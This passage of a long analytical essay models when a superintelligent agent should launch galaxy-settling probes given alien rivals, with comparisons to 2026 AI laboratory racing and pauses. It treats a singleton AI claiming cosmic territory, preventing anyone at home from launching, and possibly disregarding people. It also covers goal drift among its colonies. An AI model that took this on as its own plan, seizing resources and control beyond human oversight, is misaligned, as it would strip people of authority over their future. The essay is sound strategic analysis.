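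Ivliev argues that early expansion can be a safety measure because a single disaster, such as a stellar event, a war or an AI failure, could destroy a civilization confined to one star system. Sending copies elsewhere is rational if the chance of such a disaster multiplied by the value at stake exceeds the value of the resources used to send them. He estimates that launching one of his small, slow probes would take only about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, so even a small chance of disaster would justify a launch.

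This comparison leaves out the chance that the copies themselves cause the disaster because they all share a flaw. But the agent has options between staying at home and launching its full expansion. Ivliev mentions probes that cannot copy themselves as one of the safer options. A few of these could carry backups to nearby stars, including an earlier version of the agent that it could later use to check whether its goals had drifted. The backups would lower h, which would give the agent more time to design the self-copying probes.

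*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a wide expansion would make disaster more likely. Spreading out protects a civilization from asteroids and supernovae, but not from vacuum decay or hostile self-replicating machines, which any settlement could unleash. If each settlement had a one in a trillion chance per year of starting such a disaster, a hundred billion settlements would between them face about a 10 per cent chance every year. The post concludes that an effective system of government has to be in place before anyone leaves for the stars.

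That argument is about human colonies with independent governments. A singleton's colonies might all follow the same careful policy if their goals did not diverge, and then none would release hostile machines on purpose. More colonies would still mean more chances of an accident. The agent should therefore include its future colonies' behaviour in p, and settle before launch how they will make decisions.

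A commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* replies that fast probes sent in opposite directions would eventually be too far apart for any single disaster to reach them all. This is true in the very long run, because cosmic expansion will cut distant regions off from each other, but it would not protect the agent soon. Probes launched at half the speed of light get only about 4 billion light years from home. A bubble of vacuum decay that started at home could overtake all of them at any time in the next 20 billion years or so. Early expansion is a much better defence against disasters that stay local or spread slowly.

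### How the goal changes the answer

All of this assumes that the agent is free to take galaxies and wants as many as it can get. Olson doubts that people would leave a superintelligence so free. He thinks an AI is unlikely to expand merely because nobody set a limit, since instructions that confine it to a small region of space and time should be much easier to write than instructions to "make everyone happy". That seems reasonable if the designers think to set a limit and it survives later changes to the AI, including the creation of successors. People might also tell the AI to expand, and it would then have whatever goal they gave it.

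If that goal values every galaxy equally, the stopping rule applies unchanged. If the agent needs only a few galaxies, rivals give it almost no reason to hurry. Suppose it wants everything within 10 million light years, all fronts move at half the speed of light, and it would meet its rivals after 488 million years if it launched now. It could wait more than 900 million years before they took anything it wanted. Many goals probably lie between these two. For an agent whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its territory, a year's delay loses half as much as under the first goal, so it should accept about half as much risk.

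An agent with impartial goals also cares what happens in territory that rivals hold. If the rivals would fill a galaxy with happy lives much as the agent would, the agent loses little by letting them have it. It also loses less if it destroys itself, because the rivals would settle much of the space it left empty. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that rivals who share our values would put the galaxies to good use even if no civilization from Earth ever expanded.

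How much territory an agent should expect rivals to take depends partly on how it makes decisions. *Other civilizations would claim 84% of our cosmic resources* estimates that if humanity never expanded, others would eventually claim 84 per cent of its potential territory as a best guess, or 64 per cent as a conservative figure. Both figures assume evidential decision theory, in which an agent counts what its choice implies about the choices of its exact copies elsewhere. Universes where civilizations are common contain more of these copies, so they get extra weight. For an agent that counts only the effects it causes itself, the post finds that most of the territory would probably stay empty.

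We can add this to the stopping rule. Let f be the value of a galaxy in rival hands compared with one of the agent's own, and let s be the share of its territory that rivals would take if it failed. If every galaxy that it loses through delay also goes to them, it should launch when the remaining risk is about

k × r × (1 − f)/(1 − f × s)

If rivals' galaxies are worthless to the agent, f is 0 and the formula reduces to the original rule. If they are worth half as much as its own and s is 84 per cent, the agent should accept about 14 per cent less risk. If they are worth as much as its own, it has no reason to race. Valuing rivals' galaxies therefore always makes the agent more patient, even though it makes the agent's own failure less of a loss.

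This holds only if the failure leaves the rivals unharmed. Vacuum decay would spread into their territory, and badly designed probes might attack them. An impartial agent would count that damage too, so it should be much more careful to avoid these mistakes than an agent that cares only about its own galaxies.

The agent might instead believe that its rivals would do something terrible with the space they took, such as fill it with suffering. Then f is negative, and both delay and failure look worse. If a galaxy in rival hands is as bad as one of the agent's own is good, and s is again 84 per cent, the agent should accept about 9 per cent more risk than the basic rule allows. The increase never exceeds about 19 per cent, however terrible the agent thinks its rivals are, because a failed launch would give them most of its territory. Such rivals are a strong reason for haste only if they would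 take little of the territory that a failure left empty.

Some impartial agents care about average rather than total welfare. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that such an agent's decisions matter most where its own territory would be a large share of all settled territory. Unless it expects to gain a great deal from trading with other civilizations, it should therefore act as if it is probably alone. It would then use an r close to 0.2 parts per billion and wait almost as long as an agent that knew it had no rivals.

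An agent that chases tiny chances of enormous gains is the hardest to predict. If it values territory by its square, so that twice as many galaxies are worth four times as much, each year of delay loses it twice as much and it should accept about twice the risk. That is still only about 6 in a million when k is 1,000 years and the fronts meet after 488 million. But such an agent might also build the sun-sized accelerator in the hope of finding an unlimited source of energy, even if it thought the experiment far more likely to destroy everything. Or it might never launch, because another thousand years of research would always have some minute chance of revealing a way to travel faster than light.

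## Testing the comparison with a race between AI laboratories

Under the stopping rule, expecting rivals should make a superintelligence only slightly less careful. Yet many people who work at AI companies think competition makes those companies move dangerously fast. If the same pressure acts on civilizations, the stopping rule must be incomplete. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of the laboratory race. They built it for AI but say it also suits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

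### How the race model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

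A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with skimping on safety. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by 1. That can make up for any gap in capability if µ is below 1, but seldom does if µ is 10.

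Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. On the other hand, it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut costs it ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

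s = µ/(e × n)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e × n). If µ is at least e × n, every team chooses complete safety.

When there are two teams and µ and e both equal 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half. The race then ends in disaster half the time, and each team has a 25 per cent chance of building a working AI. If both teams were completely safe, each would have a 50 per cent chance. But a team whose rival is completely safe can raise its chance to about 54 per cent by cutting its safety level to 0.82. The rival then has a reason to cut too, and both have reason to keep cutting until they reach one half.

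If each team knows its own capability x but nobody else's, it chooses

s = x/(e × n − e + 1)

so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, with a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. If it were any safer, the runner-up would gain by skimping to overtake it. In both cases, s cannot exceed 1. When µ is small enough that every possible winner skimps, the risks of disaster are

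own capability known: 1 − n × µ/((n + 1)(e × n − e + 1))

all capabilities known: 1 − µ/(e × (n + 1))

The table gives the risk of disaster in four cases, using the paper's separate formulas where µ is larger.

| Teams n | Enmity e | Capability range µ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 per cent | 67 per cent | 67 per cent |
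| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80 per cent | 83 per cent | 83 per cent |

Less enmity and a wider range of capability (µ) both make the race safer. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is fairly large. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. The race is always safest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues.

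### Why skimping rarely decides who gets a galaxy

For civilizations, the score is the date of arrival at a galaxy, and µ is the spread of those dates divided by the time that dropping all precautions would save. In Hanson and colleagues' simulations, the middle half of grabby civilizations start over a span of about 6 billion years in the half-light-speed case and 2.6 billion in the faster case. Neighbours must start closer together than that, or the earlier one would already hold the later one's home. If neighbours' dates vary by only 500 million years and full safety work takes 10,000 years, µ is 50,000.

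With two civilizations and full enmity, the model gives zero risk if neither knows its own progress or the other's. The risk is about one in 2 billion if each knows only its own progress, and one in 50,000 if each knows both. With no information, the risk stays at zero unless more than 50,000 civilizations are competing for the same galaxy.

Even one in 50,000 probably overstates the risk, because the model assumes that the winner takes everything. The risk comes from the rare races in which both sides would finish almost together, so that a tiny lead decides who gets the whole prize. Two civilizations always have a border where their fronts arrive together, but a small lead there decides only who gets the nearby galaxies. If the fronts would meet after 488 million years, an agent that launches 10,000 years late loses about 0.003 per cent of the territory it would have had.

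More alien rivals increase the pressure, but slowly. Doubling the number of civilizations in a given volume brings neighbours about 21 per cent closer, so if they all launch together, the meeting time falls by the same proportion. The risk the agent should accept rises by about 26 per cent, from 3 in a million to 4 in a million when the safety time k is 1,000 years. In the laboratory model, doubling the teams from two to four raises the risk from 50 to 75 per cent when µ and e are both 1 and the teams have no information.

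In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of the AI race, teams that ignore safety develop faster at every step, so their advantage keeps growing. But an agent that skips checks before launching its probes saves a fixed number of years only once. Leaving out safety measures would give it a lasting advantage only if that made the probes themselves faster, for instance if they carried fewer copies of their instructions to save weight.

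That is a stronger temptation. A probe 0.1 per cent faster than its rivals' would win about 0.15 per cent more territory, which could justify nearly 0.15 percentage points of extra risk. That is hundreds of times more than the agent should accept to launch sooner. But an agent with no rivals would be tempted even more, because the same gain in speed would put about 0.8 per cent more galaxies within its reach. Since waiting loses little, either agent could also spend some time making the checks lighter.

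### Who suffers from a disaster

*To regulate or not* also differs from Armstrong's model in assuming that the risk falls only on the team that ignored safety, which suits civilizations. Suppose that, in the two-team example, a failed project ruins only the team that built it, and the other team then gets its turn. With µ and e still at 1 and no information about capability, each team now chooses a safety level of about 0.78, so the risk from each project falls from 50 to 22 per cent. Teams choose more safety because the winner may fail, which gives the second team a chance it can use only if its own AI works.

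Laboratories often fear each other's mistakes as much as each other's success. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) gives the example of a company that thinks a rushed AI would go well 80 per cent of the time in its own hands but only 60 per cent in a competitor's. That company has a reason not to stop alone. This reason for racing mostly disappears between galaxies, because if a distant civilization ruins its own project, the agent can settle some of the space that civilization would have taken.

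The exceptions are disasters that spread, such as vacuum decay or hostile probes. An agent might worry that a careless rival would cause one, but launching its own probes sooner would do little to prevent that, because the rival already exists. If the agent were careless too, it would only add a second source of danger.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the decision to race into three parts: discounting of the future, the danger each laboratory imposes on the others, and the contest for the prize. The first part disappears for an agent that values all times equally, and the second is small because most of the agent's possible failures would not reach its alien rivals. That leaves mainly the contest, where the prize is a thin strip of galaxies along the border between them.

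Enmity carries over more directly. It corresponds to how much worse the agent thinks a galaxy is when controlled by a rival than when controlled by the agent itself. If the agent thinks both outcomes are equally good, e is 0 and it has no reason to race, as in the laboratory model.

### What rivals can know about each other

Laboratories can watch each other's products and hire each other's staff, but a civilization may not know that it has a rival until the two nearly meet. If a rival starts expanding from a billion light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light, it arrives only 10 million years after the first light from its expansion. That would be plenty of time for most safety work, but before that light arrived, the agent would not have known whether it was ahead or behind.

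In Armstrong's model, such ignorance is safest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests why it might also help in practice. Participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind, and their choices also depended on their opponent's last move. Nobody can react in either way to a rival they cannot see. An agent that saw an alien front would know it was behind, but by the earlier estimates a delay of hundreds of thousands of years would still be worthwhile if it removed one percentage point of risk.

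The same ignorance makes cooperation harder. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance when both face the same danger of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Civilizations a billion light years apart would wait 2 billion years for a reply to a proposal. By then their fronts would usually have met, so they cannot negotiate a treaty about when to launch.

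### The prisoner's dilemma that remains

The pressure is weak but real. Suppose the agent and all its neighbours start with a 10 per cent risk and a safety time of 1,000 years, and their fronts would meet after 488 million years. Each would choose to launch after about 10,400 years. If they all waited until 13,100 years instead, their borders would be the same and each would launch with a much smaller risk. But each could then gain territory by launching at the earlier date.

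The table shows how the agent's expected territory changes, in parts per million, compared with everyone waiting 13,100 years. The figures account for the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach during the longer wait.

| | Neighbours wait 13,100 years | Neighbours wait 10,400 years |
|---|---|---|
| Agent waits 13,100 years | 0 | loses 8 |
| Agent waits 10,400 years | gains 5 | loses 2 |

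This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever its neighbours do, the agent does better by launching earlier. But when everyone launches earlier, nobody gains territory from anyone else and they all take more risk, so each civilization loses about 2 parts in a million of what it could expect. In the two-team laboratory example, the same kind of dilemma halves each team's chance of success.

The loss from hurrying is larger when safety work is slow. With a safety time of a million years, each civilization loses about 0.2 per cent of its expected territory by hurrying, and with 10 million years it loses about 2 per cent. If the fronts would meet after only 19 million years, the losses are about 7 and 9 per cent. A treaty would be well worth having in those cases if the civilizations could make one.

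*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the view that nations face a prisoner's dilemma in which racing to artificial general intelligence is always the better choice. It argues that racing increases several risks, may bring smaller benefits than it seems to, and makes opponents more likely to race too. The argument about opponents is weaker between civilizations, because a rival cannot respond to a launch it has not seen. The superintelligence's choice might still matter if similar agents reason alike and so tend to make the same choice, even without contact.

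### What laboratories did in 2026

AI laboratories are much closer together than civilizations, and their staff describe the pressure this creates. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

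Some companies then began to discuss restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. *OpenAI envisage de ralentir la course à l'IA* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, raised the possibility of slowing down with his staff in September, hoping that competitors would do the same. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Altman would match Anthropic's commitment to admit outside evaluators, and that Amodei wanted an exemption from US antitrust law so that companies could coordinate. Agreement remains difficult, as The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* points out, but these companies can at least talk to each other.

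In November, Anthropic went further and delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

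The pause probably slowed the race very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates a median delay in dangerous capabilities of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The company paused one training run while the rest of its research continued. The pause may still have been useful for security and alignment, which the estimate does not measure.

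A more effective proposal is to make companies wait before using a new model to help build later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will experiment with 14 days. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. For the 14-day wait, the estimates are about 2 and 4 weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model of rapid AI progress and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. In both cases, research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

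These delays are short compared with the time safety may take. Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's view that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making it very small would take many years. If laboratories' progress varies by about a year and the safety work takes two, µ is one half, compared with 50,000 for civilizations. With two teams, full enmity and no information, Armstrong's model then gives a 75 per cent risk of disaster. This figure is not a forecast, because the risk would be zero if enmity were 0.25. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

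Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. An agent that would otherwise meet its rivals after 488 million years would have to wait about 200 million years to lose half its territory. So we can infer little from the behaviour of laboratories about how long such an agent would wait. Their behaviour does show that an actor can choose to delay even when its competitors are close.

Amodei also describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's safety practices to attract staff and customers. He says that when recruits told other companies that a particular practice had drawn them to Anthropic, those companies became much more interested in it. Civilizations that have never met have no shared pool of recruits, so each would need its own reasons to be careful.

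### Planning for the worst case

Someone who expects haste could reply that the agent does not know when it will meet its rivals, so it might plan for the nearest ones it cannot rule out. Naudé reasons similarly about humanity, suggesting that an alien AI may eventually drive us extinct if we have no advanced AI of our own, and that having one would give us at least a small chance of survival.

An agent that plans for near rivals should still prepare for a long time before it launches. In the faster of the two simulations by Hanson and colleagues, one per cent of civilizations meet a neighbour within 6 million years. An agent that plans for that meeting time, and whose safety time is 1,000 years, should prepare for about 6,000 years and launch with a risk of one in 4,000. Launching at once with a 10 per cent risk would be justified only if the worst case were a meeting within about 13,500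 years. For a meeting that soon, a rival that launched in the same year would again have to be inside the Milky Way.

It also matters how much the agent could win in each case. At a given speed, its territory grows with the cube of the meeting time, so it would get about 17,000 times as much if the fronts met after 488 million years as after 19 million. An agent that wants as much territory as possible on average should give the distant case correspondingly more weight. If we ignore cosmic expansion, the yearly loss it should use is

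r = 1.5 × (average of T²)/(average of T³)

If meetings after 488 million years and after 2.226 billion years seem equally likely, r is 0.70 parts in a billion, barely more than the 0.67 for the later meeting alone.

With a safety time of 1,000 years, an agent that plans for meeting a rival after 19 million years launches about 3,200 years earlier than one that plans for 488 million. Planning for the near rival when the rival is in fact distant loses about 6,000 times as much territory as the opposite mistake. An agent trying to limit its greatest possible regret should therefore lean towards the longer wait.

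The reply is stronger if safety work is slow and the agent cares mainly about doing as well as it can in the worst case. With a safety time of a million years, the agent accepts a 7 per cent risk if it plans for a meeting after 19 million years, and a 0.3 per cent risk if it plans for one after 488 million. Such an agent would hurry because of rivals it had never seen. But it should be just as pessimistic about its own work. Its probes might contain a flaw that only the last few checks would find, and launching early would then ruin the project even if the nearest rival were billions of light years away.

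If the agent mainly fears attack, it can prepare to defend its home without sending self-copying probes to other galaxies. A flawed expansion would make the agent less safe, because it would have to defend itself against its own probes as well as alien rivals.

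## Checking whether competition returns after the launch

Suppose the agent takes its time and launches flawless probes. Millions of years later, it has colonies around billions of stars, each able to build and launch its own probes. If the colonies begin to race each other for the galaxies that are still empty, their competition will bring back the haste that the agent avoided before the first launch.

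### How settled regions lose touch

Nothing travels faster than light, so a colony on the far side of the Milky Way would wait more than a hundred thousand years for an answer from home, and one in the nearest large galaxy would wait 5 million. Each colony would therefore have to make almost all its decisions alone.

Cosmic expansion eventually makes the separation permanent. By Olson's figure, seven in eight of the galaxies that fast probes reach can never send a message home. Light leaving now could cover 16.5 billion light years, and a probe moving at nearly the speed of light has to share that distance with its reply. Replies can therefore get home only from galaxies within half that distance, about 8 billion light years, and a sphere with half the radius has one eighth of the volume. Slower probes reach fewer galaxies, but a smaller share of those galaxies can't send a message home.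 If the probes travel at half the speed of light and refuel often enough to keep it up, the share is about seven in ten.

Orders from home can reach more galaxies because they only have to travel one way. An order sent a billion years after the launch would still reach about four fifths of the galaxies that light could have reached at the start. The agent could therefore send out probes that only claim a galaxy and wait for instructions. This would give it much longer to settle its plans, but the probes would have to be designed to obey reliably from the start, and the agent would never learn whether the distant ones had obeyed.

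Sandberg says that in about 100 billion years, only groups of galaxies held together by gravity will still be in contact, most of them less than 65 million light years across. No single decision-maker could then govern all the territory, so the agent would no longer be a singleton in the sense used here. At best, it would have become a great many separate decision-makers that still agreed. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, think such agreement could last, because decisions made before the launch might still hold after contact is lost, especially if they enforce themselves.

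Others, such as Phil Torres, expect conflict in space. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls his "Hobbesian picture" largely flawed. Colonies with no common ruler would still need something to compete for before they fought or raced. While the expansion lasts, they can compete for the empty space ahead of them.

### Burning the cosmic commons

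*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models the effects of competition for that space. In the model, colonists travel between "oases", places with resources, such as stars. A seed lands at an oasis, grows into a colony and launches more seeds. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first.

Let R be the resources a colony has built up when it launches, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds that must set out for one to survive the journey. The average number of seeds that survive is

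G = R/(C × A)

A colony can raise R by growing for longer before it launches. Faster seeds and tougher seeds both take more resources, but tougher seeds survive more often, which lowers A. The speed of the frontier is the length of one hop divided by the time one generation takes, including growth and flight.

Suppose each frontier colony has 100 surviving seeds. One colony then launches a little earlier, or spends more on each seed, so it has only 50 survivors but its line advances slightly faster. Its descendants still multiply, and they reach each new oasis first. After enough generations they make up the whole frontier, and the lines with 100 survivors have nothing left to settle ahead of them. Even faster lines can then displace the lines with 50 in the same way. This stops only when G has fallen to one, meaning that on average only one of the seeds an oasis launches survives to found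 a colony, and by then the frontier colonies are putting everything they can into speed.

Colonies would also devote enormous resources to making their seeds tougher. If the danger is the same in every light year, making seeds twice as hard to destroy reduces the number a colony must send to the square root of the original number. A million tougher seeds could then replace a trillion ordinary ones, so a colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each.

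The founder's wishes make no difference to this result. The founder may have wanted the colonies to fill the universe with happy lives, but a colony that stops to create them falls behind, and its descendants are missing from the frontier. Colonies that fall behind by accident inherit the frontier's preferences, so they hurry to catch up and don't build anything lasting. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Resources that allow rapid growth disappear, while starlight and other slow resources go to waste. (A slower wave of colonists might use them later. If it moved at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, it would reach about half as much space.)

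Even in this model, selection for speed at the frontier is a poor argument for an early launch. When the danger in flight is constant, frontier colonies wait to launch until their own growth starts to slow, because a fast-growing colony gains more from the resources it adds by waiting than it loses by leaving later. Hanson suggests that colonists who cared only about keeping up with the frontier would not leave the solar system in earnest until economic growth there slowed.

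The result depends on colonies having different values, or values that can mutate, and being free to act on them. Descendants must inherit those values, and the wave must travel far enough for small advantages to add up. Hanson says other assumptions are also reasonable, and leaves coordination between colonies and drift in their preferences for later work.

### How much room selection has

Sandberg replies that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection can act over many generations. If each hop covered 100 light years, a line of colonies would need 100 million generations to cross 10 billion light years. In the plan he worked out with Armstrong, probes travel directly from home to every reachable galaxy, and each probe then sends others to the stars around it. That takes two generations. Stopping to refuel every billion years might raise the number to a few dozen.

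The direct plan also leaves the colonies much less to race for. By the time the first colony can launch anything, probes from home are already on their way to every galaxy it might want. The colony could get there first only by building a faster probe, and it could not gain much if the original probes were travelling at nearly the highest possible speed.

We can estimate how much a faster line would win if the hops were short. As it advanced, it would also spread sideways along the front and cut off its slower neighbours. If it is faster by a small fraction e and arises at a distance r from home, then by the time the front has reached a distance R, it holds a cone with a half-angle of roughly

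√(2e) × ln(R/r)

radians. Suppose it arises 100,000 light years from home and the front has reached 10 billion light years. With a 1 per cent advantage in speed, it holds about half of the whole front. With 0.1 per cent, it holds about 6 per cent, and with one part in a million, less than a ten-thousandth. Many faster lines could arise, and their shares would add up, but none could gain more speed than the founder had left to be gained. If the first probes travelled at half the speed of light, a mutant could be nearly twice as fast. If they travelled at 99.99 per cent, it could be only 0.01 per cent faster, and would win less than 1 per cent of the front. An agent that waited until it had the fastest possible probes would therefore be protecting itself against its own colonies as well as gaining on alien rivals.

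A colony could keep up without giving up the founder's goals. It could expand as fast as its rivals until the frontier had passed, and only then use its resources for what the founder wanted. The instructions to do this would be a tiny part of what a probe has to carry. Even if they slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, it would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. Selection would remove colonies that spent their resources too soon, but would have little effect on those that waited.

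The race itself might still use a lot of resources, but Sandberg finds that going as fast as possible takes a very small share of those within reach. He considers probes so fast that the radiation filling space would create new particles when it hit them. To launch them, a civilization would need the resources of a region only 464 times as wide as it would need for probes at 87 per cent of the speed of light. Even if the slower launch used up the entire solar system, the faster one would use about a hundred million solar systems, and the reachable universe has some 10^22 stars. Colonies could use more than that if they sent huge numbers of probes that would probably fail, but they would have little reason to if the founder's probes had already claimed most of the galaxies.

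### Whether colonies would keep the founder's goals

Selection also needs variation, and accurate copying could remove most of it. Suppose each bit in a computer's memory has a 1.5 in 100 billion chance of flipping on any day, which is plausible for ordinary memory today. Without correction, these flips would scramble the memory over a billion years. To prevent this, the computer could store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. An error would then last only if most of the copies flipped on the same day.

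The table shows how many errors to expect over a billion years in a one-petabyte archive (about 8 × 10^15 bits).

| Copies of each bit | Expected errors in a billion years |
|---|---|
| 1 | about half of all the bits |
| 3 | 2 million |
| 5 | 0.0001 |
| 7 | 5 × 10^−15 |
| 9 | 3 × 10^−25 |

With nine copies, the agent could keep an archive at every star in the reachable universe for a billion years with only about a 0.3 per cent chance of even one wrong bit in any of them. A dormant probe could not check itself every day, but comparing its nine copies once every thousand years would hold the chance of an error in a billion-year flight to about 0.5 per cent. Radiation in flight might raise that chance.

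These figures assume that errors are independent. A fault in the vote-counting circuit could corrupt every copy at once, as could a design flaw that made them all fail in the same year. The computers would also need repairs and new parts for a billion years, so the machines that made the parts would have to be just as reliable.

Storing a goal perfectly also doesn't guarantee that a colony will pursue it. An agent whose goals are separate from the rest of its mind can learn and improve itself without changing them. But if its goals are mixed up with everything it has learned, as they may be in an AI trained on data, a colony's experience could change what it wants without any copying error. The colony could guard against this by keeping an unaltered copy of the founder and letting it veto major decisions. But that copy would have to understand a civilization perhaps a billion years more advanced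 than itself, which might be difficult.

Two colonies with the same goal could also disagree about how to achieve it because they had seen different things. They might then make different plans, but they would have no reason to fight over a galaxy if each expected the other to use it well.

A goal that refers to its owner is much more dangerous. If the founder wants to control as much territory as possible itself, each colony with a perfect copy of that goal wants territory for itself, so accurate copying makes the colonies rivals. If the founder instead wants there to be as many happy lives as possible, no colony cares which of them creates those lives. The agent would have to get this right before the launch, but it can do so by thinking, so this probably wouldn't take long compared with the delays considered here.

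### What a racing frontier could waste

Sandberg still thinks settlement could go badly wrong. Nobody can enforce an agreement between colonies that have lost contact, so if the founder left them with bad ground rules or none, they could waste a great deal. He thinks using resources too early could lose a factor of 10^30.

The factor comes from the aestivation hypothesis, which Sandberg and colleagues proposed as an answer to the Fermi paradox. Animals that aestivate sleep through the hot season, and advanced civilizations might have a similar reason to sleep through the present age of the universe. Erasing a bit of information takes an amount of energy proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. A computer can avoid most erasures by making its calculations reversible, but it must still erase bits to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute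 zero. In about 1.4 trillion years it will cool to around 3 × 10^−30 degrees and stay there, and the same energy will then allow about 10^30 times as many erasures. By this estimate, the Earth's mass alone would power more computation in that era than the whole observable universe could today.

This would not be a reason to delay the launch, because galaxies would still be moving out of reach. A civilization should claim them early and save them for later. But colonies that used up their resources in a race would waste nearly everything.

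Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the argument assumes a computer has to release its waste heat into the background radiation. They argue that a computer uses up order, meaning how far a system is from the most disordered state it could be in. A computer can use one bit of order to erase one bit of error at any temperature. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures until both reach the same temperature. The number of possible erasures depends on the initial amount of order, so waiting for a colder universe does not increase it.

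Waiting helps only once a civilization controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every such difference within it. If its matter is then x times as hot as the background, the number of erasures it can still power is proportional to

x − 1 − ln x

This is 6.7 when x is 10 and 94 when x is 100, so it is better to let the background cool first. A civilization that exploited each small difference as soon as it appeared would get almost nothing from the cooling. Bennett and colleagues point out that even at this stage, it could get more work done without waiting by walling off some of the background radiation and using it as another store. That takes matter, so as the universe cools, a civilization has one more reason to take control of as much of it as possible, including parts that are otherwise useless.

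The reply seems right about the present universe, which is full of stars and other things that are far from equally warm. It removes the main reason to think that anything a colony does now costs it 10^30 times as much later. But it applies to a civilization that computes reversibly and keeps control of its waste heat. If a civilization lets heat escape into the background too early, it does give up some of what it could have gained by waiting. Colonies in a race would probably be careless about this, so Sandberg's advice to settle the ground rules before contact is lost still holds, even if the loss he gives is far too high. (Bennett and colleagues also warn that their model leaves out features of the real background radiation that might undermine both sides of the argument.)

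### Preventing later launches from home

Olson worries about what a group that launches a probe might do to the people who stay behind. Because a later, faster probe can overtake an earlier one, the group has a strong reason to stop anyone else from ever launching. Olson is thinking of small, fanatical groups on Earth, and finds it hard to imagine many "nice" ways for them to do this. Political control becomes unreliable in less than a century, and at worst a group might try to destroy everyone it left behind.

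People who think nobody should settle the universe face a similar problem. If they prevented every launch for a thousand years and then lost control just long enough for one probe to leave, the universe would fill up anyway. Olson concludes that they would do better to send out their own probes, which would use almost no resources and only keep others from settling.

A singleton can already stop anyone at home from launching, and it wouldn't need extreme measures. Accelerating a single 5-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes as much energy as nearly 90 large power stations produce in a year, which would be hard to hide from an agent that controlled the solar system. Slow probes need far less energy, but they could not overtake anything. An agent that cared nothing for people might get rid of them anyway, but fear of a later launch would add little to its reasons.

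Its own future self would be a greater threat. If its goals stayed the same, a second launch with better probes would improve on the first. But if its goals became corrupted after the first launch, it might send faster probes that claimed distant galaxies before its existing colonies could. To prevent this, it would have to keep its goals stable until no later probe could overtake the first ones. For a galaxy a billion light years away, this would take about 10 million years if the first probes travel at 99 per cent of the speed of light, and about a billion years if they travel at half the speed of light.

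## Weighing the reasons that rivals give for restraint

So far, this report has treated rivals mostly as a reason to hurry. But an agent that expects to have neighbours for billions of years might also want to build strong defences, earn a good reputation, or follow a rule that it hopes its neighbours will follow too. Any of these could justify launching later.

### Whether anyone could take a settled galaxy

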